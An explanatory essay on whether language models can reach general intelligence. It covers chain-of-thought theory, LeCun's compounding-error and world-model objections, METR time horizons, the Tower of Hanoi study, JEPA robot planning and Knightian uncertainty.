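In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input.

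| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems solvable with about $\log n$ bits of working memory |
| About $n$ | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the balls |
| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last row covers nearly everything that people normally ask a computer to compute. The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The network has nowhere to keep the tape, but its own text can record every move and every symbol written. To read the current square, the model adds up the past moves to find its position, looks back for the last time it was at that position, and copies the symbol it wrote then. Attention can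 do all of these lookups. One written token per step of the machine is enough:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

The left side contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the right side contains those that a transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens.

The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that removes the first assumption, at least for chains of unlimited length, by showing that transformers with ordinary attention can then imitate any Turing machine. A more serious gap is that these theorems prove suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them. Real models also have a limited context, 256,000 tokens in Kolaitis and Sengupta's example, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for polynomially many steps would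 probably take too much computation to be practical.

LeCun's objection therefore holds for a single token but not for a whole answer, because a chain of thought adds tokens and, as he said himself, the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he proposed systems that would improve an internal plan step by step before turning it into words. He described them as Turing complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, but so is a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought. His remaining objection is mostly about efficiency. He called it "incredibly wasteful" to generate many texts and pick the best one, and the theorems don't contradict that.

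### Do errors compound?

A long chain of thought helps only if the model doesn't lose its way, and LeCun's other well-known argument is that it must. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. The probability that a run of $n$ tokens is right is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.01$, a run of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 tokens only 0.004% of the time. PPC Land quotes a slide from one of his seminars: "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

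The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the 2024 interview.

Recovery makes the biggest difference. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and a probability $r$ of getting back on track at each step. The chance of being on track after $n$ steps is then

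$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

If the error rate is still 1% per token, but a model that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of correcting itself at each token (a figure chosen for illustration), its chance of being on track levels off instead of falling to zero. That chance is about 83% after both 100 and 1,000 tokens.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of LeCun's argument, but it assumes that adding tokens never brings a wrong text closer to the right one. This assumption is reasonable for a finished text that the model can't revise, but it fits a chain of thought poorly, because the model can write that its last line was wrong and redo it, and only the final answer has to be correct.

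Errors also seem to be unevenly spread. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates tokens by how much they depend on distant context and cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on it strongly. If a model could go wrong only at those tokens, a 1,000-token text would have 90 chances of an error instead of 1,000. With a 1% chance of error at each, the whole text would be right about 40% of the time.

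If errors are not independent, the failure rate can also rise over time, since a mistake stays in the context and may mislead the model later. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a formula that multiplies the failure rate by $1+c$ at every step. If $c$ were 0.01, the hundredth step would fail 2.7 times as often as the first. Nobody has fitted that formula to data, so it shows only what could happen. Experiments are needed to determine whether this effect outweighs models' ability to recover from mistakes.

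### The length of tasks that agents complete

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR then fits a curve to the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than the person's.

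GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR then added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented the new results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

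These figures don't refute the formula by themselves, because the error rate $e$ may have fallen. Under the formula, the length at which a model succeeds half the time is about $0.69/e$, so halving the error rate doubles that length. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time would need an error rate of about 7 in a million. But if developers can keep lowering $e$, compounding errors give no reason to expect a fixed ceiling, and no major redesign is needed.

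METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If, as assumed, random slips at a constant rate decided the outcome, nearly every task would give mixed results. METR runs each task six times, and a model with an even chance of success on a task would succeed all six times only once in 64. GPT-5's success evidently depends more on what the task requires than on how many chances there are to slip.

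Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. By contrast, if the error rate per minute of work were constant, a system that succeeded on 90% of three-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of thirty-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily, so long tasks are harder, as one would expect on almost any theory.

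The time horizons are rough estimates. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for such uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that systematic errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

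Time horizons describe tidy tasks that a program can grade. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are also weak at judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

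The gap between tidy and messy work fits the recovery model fairly well. An agent that can run its program and read the error message finds many of its mistakes. If it has chosen a poor research question, it may see no sign of the mistake for weeks. Because METR's agents have tools, their results can't show how far a model alone would get without such feedback. The results show that an agent generating text token by token can do long, mostly correct work.

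### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not reason. The paper tested models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ discs takes $2^N-1$ moves. The models had to list all the moves, and a simulator checked them.

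The models did well on small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. According to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Claude solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Performance did not improve even when the researchers supplied the algorithm and the model only had to follow it. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it, and he saw these results as support for that view. He concluded that the chances of such models reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

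LeCun's formula does not explain the drop. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255. If a model got 127 moves right 80% of the time, and its errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, it would get 255 right 64% of the time. The models also failed a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution while solving Hanoi puzzles that needed 31 moves. Something other than steadily accumulating errors must have contributed, perhaps unfamiliarity, as Marcus thinks, or a change in how the model approached a task that looked too long.

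Critics replied that the study had mistaken a limit on output for a limit on reasoning. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the models could write only so much, and that they sometimes stopped deliberately, saying that the pattern continued. The fifteen-disc puzzle takes 32,767 moves, which at about ten tokens per move is more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. This explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but it can't fully explain failures with eight discs, which need only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen also found that models could write a correct program for the fifteen-disc puzzle, so they could produce the method, though carrying it out move by move is a separate skill.

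The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, but the study still counted the models as failing them. That was a clear mistake, but it affects only the larger versions of one puzzle, and the models had already failed with three pairs.

Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight discs, and calls this the weakness in the study's argument. He replies that AGI should combine human flexibility with the reliability of a computer, because people invented computers to avoid such mistakes. That is reasonable to want from a product, but it sets a standard well above the breadth of an ordinary person. If general intelligence means human-level breadth, a system that makes mistakes with eight discs could still qualify.

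Later results suggest that the collapse was not a fixed barrier. Readers commenting on Marcus's article reported correct solutions for eight and nine discs, though these are single anecdotes. In November 2025 a team at Cognizant's AI laboratory used language models to solve the twenty-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the models the strategy, had each call choose a single move, and took a vote among several calls for each move. If one call is wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 0.03% of the time, and more votes reduce the figure further. A harness handled the splitting and voting, so the result is weak evidence about what a pure model can do, but it shows that a small error rate per step need not ruin a very long task.

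### A theorem about every computer

Some critics claim that language models have a limit that no amount of training, written steps or voting could remove. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use the diagonal argument to prove that every language model must be wrong about something. Georg Cantor devised this argument to show that some infinities are larger than others.

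Put all the models in a numbered list, $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and all possible inputs in another, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Then define the "correct" answer to input $s_i$ as something other than what model $h_i$ outputs. With yes-or-no answers, the start of the table might look like this:

| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ | **yes** | no | yes |
| $h_1$ | no | **no** | yes |
| $h_2$ | yes | yes | **yes** |
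| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The bottom row differs from the diagonal in every column, so each model gets at least one input wrong. The list can include every model at every stage of its training, so more training doesn't prevent this.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model errs on infinitely many inputs. Their proof assigns input $s_k$ to the model numbered $k \bmod (k+1)$, but this number is always $k$, so the proof still yields only one error per model. The claim is true, and the proof is easy to fix by assigning the inputs to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each model receives infinitely many inputs.

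They also use a less artificial example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, one could store the right answers for those in a table and use the model for the rest. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. This assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A model that may say it doesn't know can avoid the errors, but it will leave some questions unanswered.

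These proofs assume only that a system computes its output from its input, and Mohsin and colleagues say that the results are independent of architecture. The proofs therefore also apply to a recurrent network, a hand-written logic program, a language model with a proof checker, and the planning system that LeCun would like to build. A program outside the original list could answer all the questions in the table correctly, but once someone adds it to the list, the same construction produces a new question that it gets wrong. If the human brain is computable, there are such questions for people too. Any successor to language models would have the same limit, so the theorem is no reason to prefer one.

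## Text, sensory data and models of the physical world

Any successor to language models would share the limit in that theorem, so the case for one needs a different argument. LeCun thinks that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and handling things, and that the method that works for text fails on sensory data. He left Meta in late 2025 and now works on an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

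### LeCun's three objections

In their 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika discussed three limits of language models. One is that nobody can predict sensory data in full detail. A language model can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is finite. A video has far too many possible next frames for that, and the earlier frames don't determine how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun said scientists get around this problem by choosing a description that leaves out whatever they cannot predict. The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, relates pressure to temperature without specifying the position of any molecule. Planets that seem to move backwards in the sky become easy to predict once scientists describe both them and the Earth as circling the Sun.

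Another limit concerns planning. LeCun thinks it requires a world model, a function that takes the state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

A system with such a function can try out actions in its model and search for a sequence that leads to a goal, even in a new situation. LeCun says that a pure language model, which lacks such a search, needs training for every situation it may encounter.

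His remaining objection is that however many answers experts are paid to write, there will always be many unusual questions they haven't covered, and on these a system that had seemed brilliant can fail at something basic.

These objections vary in strength. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks needs no expert answers, so the last objection applies mainly to questions that no program can mark. The objection about planning is partly a matter of degree. A model with a chain of thought can describe a situation, write down what would probably follow from each of several actions, and choose the best. This is a search over states and actions in words, whereas LeCun wants the search to happen in a continuous representation. Words are probably good enough for planning a holiday, but they are much less suitable for getting a gripper around the rim of a cup, where a centimetre matters. LeCun's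 alternative is designed for physical tasks like the latter, and it follows from his objection about sensory data.

### How much data a child sees

LeCun often illustrates the poverty of text with a comparison. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 MB per second. The totals are

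$$\text{text: } (20\text{ to }30)\times10^{12}\times 3\ \text{bytes}=60\text{ to }90\ \text{TB}$$

$$\text{sight: } 16{,}000\times 3{,}600\ \text{s}\times 2\ \text{MB/s}\approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

so a small child has taken in more data through the eyes alone than the model has read.

The arithmetic is correct, but raw bytes are a poor measure of information. By this count, a child who looks at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 GB, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text. Text is also repetitive, which is why it compresses so well, but an hour of looking at a ceiling is far more repetitive. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's own view that an intelligent system discards most of what its senses deliver. If he is right, the volume of data before discarding is a poor guide to how much there is to learn.

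More video has not produced a child's abilities either. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The model learned a good deal about motion but is far from matching a four-year-old. One difference is that a child chooses what to look at and can interfere with it. LeCun told Manyika that eight-month-old babies in high chairs systematically throw their toys on the floor and watch them fall. This teaches babies what their actions cause, which is harder to learn from video recorded by someone else.

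People who are blind from birth receive almost none of the 2 MB per second of visual data. They are generally intelligent by any reasonable definition, so general intelligence can't require visual data on that scale. But they do hear, touch things and move around, so their example doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

The comparison works better as an argument about efficiency. Even if someone had talked to the four-year-old at 150 words a minute through every waking hour, the child would have heard only 144 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth of 20 trillion. Yet four-year-olds can hold a conversation. Either their other experience makes language much easier to learn, as LeCun would say, or the human brain starts with advantages that a language model lacks. The byte counts don't show which explanation is right.

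### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which makes its predictions in a learned representation instead of in pixels. One of the simplest examples comes from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote. The model has two parts. An encoder turns a video frame $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, called an embedding. A predictor takes this embedding and an action $a_t$, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the embedding of the next frame:

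$$z_t=\mathrm{enc}(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t)$$

Training adjusts both parts to reduce the distance between the prediction and the embedding of the frame that actually came next:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The network predicts an embedding of the next frame rather than its pixels. If a lamp flickers at random, encoding the flicker makes the embedding harder to predict and raises the loss, so training favours an encoder that ignores it. Encoding the position of a block that the arm is pushing doesn't raise the loss in this way, because the position is predictable.

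The same incentive can make the representation useless. If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every frame, prediction becomes trivial and the loss falls to zero, but the embedding contains no information. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA aims to prevent it.

V-JEPA 2 uses two copies of the encoder. The predictor tries to match the output of the second copy, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's past weights, and training does not adjust the second copy directly. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that it does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity, so nobody fully understands why. They add a second term to the loss instead:

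$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

$Z$ stands for the embeddings of a batch of frames. SIGReg projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder if their distribution along these directions departs from a standard bell curve. Identical embeddings would form a single spike in every direction and incur a large penalty. Only $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, needs much tuning, whereas the closest earlier method had six such settings.

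To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, which gives an embedding $z_g$. It then looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome after $H$ steps comes closest to the goal:

$$a^*_{1:H}=\arg\min_{a_{1:H}}\lVert \hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$$

In practice, the system draws many random sequences of actions, runs each through the predictor, keeps the best and draws new sequences similar to those. After several rounds, this produces a plan. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, then takes another picture and plans again, because small prediction errors add up over a long plan. JEPA therefore also suffers from compounding errors, which LeCun criticizes in language models, and like them it needs chances to correct itself.

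### Results from V-JEPA 2 to AMI Labs

Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of videos. They then froze the encoder, which has up to a billion parameters, and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The video came with a record of the arm's movements, but no labels for the robot's task or whether it had succeeded.

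They tested the resulting model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate human operators. Octo had already been trained on over a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on the same collection of robot videos. The success rates below are averages over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
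|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 does much better than Octo on most tasks, but twenty trials give only rough figures. Its success rate was higher for picking up and placing the box than for just grasping it, which would be odd if the numbers were precise. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers helped the model by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

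A second comparison tests LeCun's claim about pixels more directly. Assran and colleagues used Cosmos, a model that generates video, as the world model in the same planning procedure. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although it considered ten times as many candidate plans per round, and in that laboratory it completed the task 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. This is decent evidence that generating video is a wasteful way to plan a robot's movements, but weaker evidence that the approach can't work, since the team tested one video generator on one graphics card and had adapted it to the robot themselves.

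Later models need much less computation to plan. LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics card in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times as fast as models built on large pre-trained vision networks, with competitive success rates in simulated tasks. Reliability has improved less. In a comparison in *UniJEPA* (2026), planning succeeded 71.2% of the time with V-JEPA 2, 68.9% with LeWorldModel and 75.8% with the newer UniJEPA.

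AMI Labs published a group of papers in October 2026 that address the weaknesses of the earlier systems. According to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), one of them, H-JEPA, stacks several JEPA models. The higher levels predict further ahead in less detail and pass intermediate goals to the level below, so nobody has to supply pictures of those goals. With three levels, the success rate for steering a simulated four-legged robot through a maze rose from 18% to 73%. RoboJEPA, released the same day, has up to 8 billion parameters and covers several kinds of robot. Its developers report a scaling law, meaning that the model's planning ability varies predictably with the computing power used to train it. Such laws are a large part of why companies spent so much on language models.

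A direct comparison with a language model followed at the end of the month. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a study in which LeCun and his collaborator Randall Balestriero argue that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. This would support LeCun's view that size cannot make up for the wrong kind of training, at least for the aspects of the world that the study measured. A better picture of the world does not necessarily mean that the model can do more.

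AMI has not said what it will sell. Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" (summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026). Its researchers have also applied JEPA to driving and to financial data. These results make JEPA a serious method for planning movement. But they cover a tiny part of what a person or a language model can do, so they don't yet show that JEPA is a better route to general intelligence.

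### Whether prediction leads to a model of the world

LeCun's critics argue that to predict text very well, a network has to model whatever produced it, so a world model should develop from training on text alone. The best-known early evidence came from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out the state of each square from the transformer's activations, and it mostly succeeded. When they altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the transformer's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe was enough if it classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white.

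A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network relies on it when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by training a network further on a small set of examples that fit a known theory, then looking at how it extrapolates. A network that has learned the theory should treat two situations alike if they are the same under the theory.

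Their main example is planetary motion. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses and the distance:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law also covers situations that Kepler never considered. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know which kind of knowledge a transformer acquires. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, wrote the positions as 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would stay where it was.

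They then trained it further to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test they used about 10,000 simulated systems. An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so they included two known forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. A program then searched for the formula that best described the transformer's answers. It found a different one for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One of them was

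$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which does not even contain the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law all five times, so the task was possible.

The Othello results were more mixed, and it would be too strong to say that the transformer had no world model. Its first choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some squares wrong but the same legal moves. The transformer had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to choose a move. But training on moves had taught it a lot that it could reuse. When it had to learn which colour had more discs on the board, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an identical network without that training.

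Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to choices in the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were neighbours and had to learn this from the data. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

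Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that the networks learned to recover from their own errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With the last 100 positions, a probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$, where 1 is a perfect fit) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, it could read off the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because they determine where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

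The networks with the longer context learned Kepler's method and predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour a description of the data over the mechanism behind it. Liu and colleagues think only the mechanism would carry over to situations unlike the training data, but they did not test this.

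This is a problem for the idea that good enough prediction must produce a world model, but it is less clear that it counts against language models in particular. The networks in these experiments were small and trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training text contains Newton's law in thousands of places. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each was given 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, which were not identified as forces, and had to fill in the other values. Most of the results were poor, so training on text that contains the law was not enough for the models to recognise where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now well out of date.

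JEPA also learns by prediction, so it could learn a shortcut, as the transformers trained on planetary orbits did. Its best protection is probably the actions in its training data, because the effects of actions show which changes cause which. The transformers' training data included no actions.

### Models that see and act

Many developers have responded to LeCun's objection by training on more than text. In September 2026 World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, introduced a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model generates up to a minute of detailed video while the user controls the camera, and keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions. LeCun expects this kind of generative model to work badly, but its developers say that it keeps improving with more computing power.

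LeCun is right that nobody can write down a probability for every possible frame, but a generator does not need those probabilities. A diffusion model, the type used in Atlas, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until one plausible picture remains, without computing the probabilities of all the others. The rest of LeCun's objection is that a system which has to act should not devote effort to appearance. The slow planning with Cosmos supports this claim. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, also supports it with the finding that video models' internal states contain more information about actions when the models are trained to predict the future than when they are trained to reconstruct their input.

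Robot developers have also built on language models. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs movements. To make RT-2 in 2023, Google DeepMind took a model of images and text and trained it further on robot data, with each movement written as a short string of tokens. The aim was to let the robot use what the model had learned from the web, such as what a cup is and what people do with one, which a robot would not learn from 62 hours of arm movements alone.

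Researchers are now combining the two approaches, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) lists several robot systems that do so. VLA-JEPA trains a vision-language-action model together with a JEPA-style world model that forecasts future states, while JEPA-VLA adds the frozen features of a video JEPA to existing vision-language-action models. Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos, and the combined model led others of its size (8 billion parameters) on several tests. They also expect to need language models to give robots goals, since people would rather describe a goal, such as a cup on a shelf, than supply a photograph of it.

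Whether such systems are still language models depends on what the name refers to. RT-2 began as a language model and still produces tokens. Atlas generates what comes next, but text is only one of the four kinds of data it learned from. V-JEPA 2 by itself predicts no tokens. Developers who once held that text alone would be enough have conceded LeCun's point by adding video and robot data. Adding this data is still consistent with the view that predicting the next piece of data would be enough, because RT-2 and Atlas do that with different data. Developers of robot systems that contain a JEPA have moved further towards LeCun's position, since they have adopted his training objective as well as sensory data.

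How much this matters for general intelligence again depends on the definition. A system could satisfy DeepMind's levels or Hendrycks and colleagues' list without being able to pick up a box, though the list gives points for interpreting visual input. If general intelligence also includes the ability to cook, nurse or repair a roof, a 25% success rate at grasping a box shows how far robots still had to go in 2025, with or without a language model.

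## Situations that the training data did not foresee

LeCun's complaint that a pure language model needs training for every situation it may encounter applies to anything that learns from a fixed set of examples, including robots. Developers can keep adding examples, but only of situations that somebody has recorded or thought of. Some researchers believe that coping with unforeseen situations is a large part of general intelligence. The best-known tests of this ability are the ARC-AGI puzzles and games, and the newest test went from almost unsolved to fully solved between March and November 2026.

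### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk has odds that someone knows or can estimate. A fire insurer can't tell which houses will burn down this year, but can estimate how many from past claims. Knight used "uncertainty" only for cases where there are no odds to go by, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. It is also called "unknown unknowns", though people also use that phrase for obstacles to general intelligence that nobody has identified yet, which are a separate problem.

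*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have given a probability for its invention, because they would have had to think of the wheel first.

Milton Friedman thought Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid. He wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Betting behavior gives this view some support. If you offer a person bets at different odds, they will accept some and refuse others, and the odds at which they switch imply a probability. A neural network fits Friedman's description even better than a person does, because it computes probabilities for any input.

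Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman has no basis for estimating the year in which someone will invent the graphics chip. They also point out that no theory guarantees sensible output from a network when the input is far from its training data. Friedman may be right that there is always a number, but a system that has to act needs a good one. Some precautions also work without a number. Carrying spare fuel makes an aircraft slightly more expensive to fly on a normal day, but it lets the aircraft cope with a closed runway and many problems that nobody listed in advance.

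### Anticipate and train, or diversify and filter

Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning leaves Knightian uncertainty out of its mathematics. The standard theory assumes that the examples a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Reinforcement learning usually makes the same assumption about the environment, and the agent learns to maximise

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}$$

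where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its real size. Training also tends to divide experience into separate episodes, and nothing carries over from one to the next. A robot can then earn a higher score by straining its motors to finish slightly sooner, because the wear disappears when the episode ends. In a factory the wear would add up.

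Training against foreseen risks can make unforeseen ones worse, because an optimiser uses up whatever the formal description gives no value to, such as spare fuel or the life of a motor, and this is often what would have helped in an emergency. Lehman and colleagues see the mortgage crisis of 2007 as partly a case of this. Firms relied on financial models built on the assumption that defaults on high-risk loans would not all happen at once, and optimised against those models as if the risk were contained. Something similar can happen when a company releases many copies of one system. Testing a single self-driving car can't show that hundreds will fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

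Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate and train". Developers collect as many different problems as they can, add the variations they can imagine, train one model on all of them and release it. If the model fails at something new, they add that to the collection and train again. Some researchers have tried to avoid this with meta-learning, training a model on many tasks so that it learns how to learn. But someone still has to choose the range of tasks. After enough practice within that range, the model only needs to recognise which variation it faces and apply a solution it already has.

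One example of what can go wrong is an agent that has learned to tell edible from deadly mushrooms by cap size and thickness, and then finds an unknown species whose measurements lie among those of the edible ones. If the agent interpolates, it will eat the mushroom, while a sensible forager will leave it alone because a mistake could be fatal. Detecting that something is new is only part of the solution, because the right response depends on the situation. Leaving the mushroom means missing one meal, but a car that stops for everything unfamiliar will cause accidents.

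Lehman and colleagues contrast this with biological evolution, which they call "diversify and filter". Mutation keeps producing variants without any forecast of what they will face. Each lineage is in effect a bet on how to survive, and unforeseen conditions eliminate the losing bets. Species are also part of one another's environment, so an adaptation in one creates new problems for others. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Although their ancestors had never encountered the lakes, they outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. People who learned to drive in the United States manage, uneasily, in Britain, but Lehman and colleagues found it hard to imagine a self-driving system trained only on American data doing the same.

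The comparison somewhat overstates how robust evolution's products are, because it leaves out the failures. Mussels that reached a foreign harbour and died out never clogged any pipes, so they don't come up as examples. Trilobites lasted for more than 200 million years and still became extinct. Life as a whole is very robust, but most of the species that ever existed are extinct, and no company could develop driving systems the same way, by releasing ten thousand and keeping the ones that don't crash. Lehman and colleagues instead suggest research on simulated worlds in which agents keep creating new problems for one another. They knew of no work that had directly tackled Knightian uncertainty this way.

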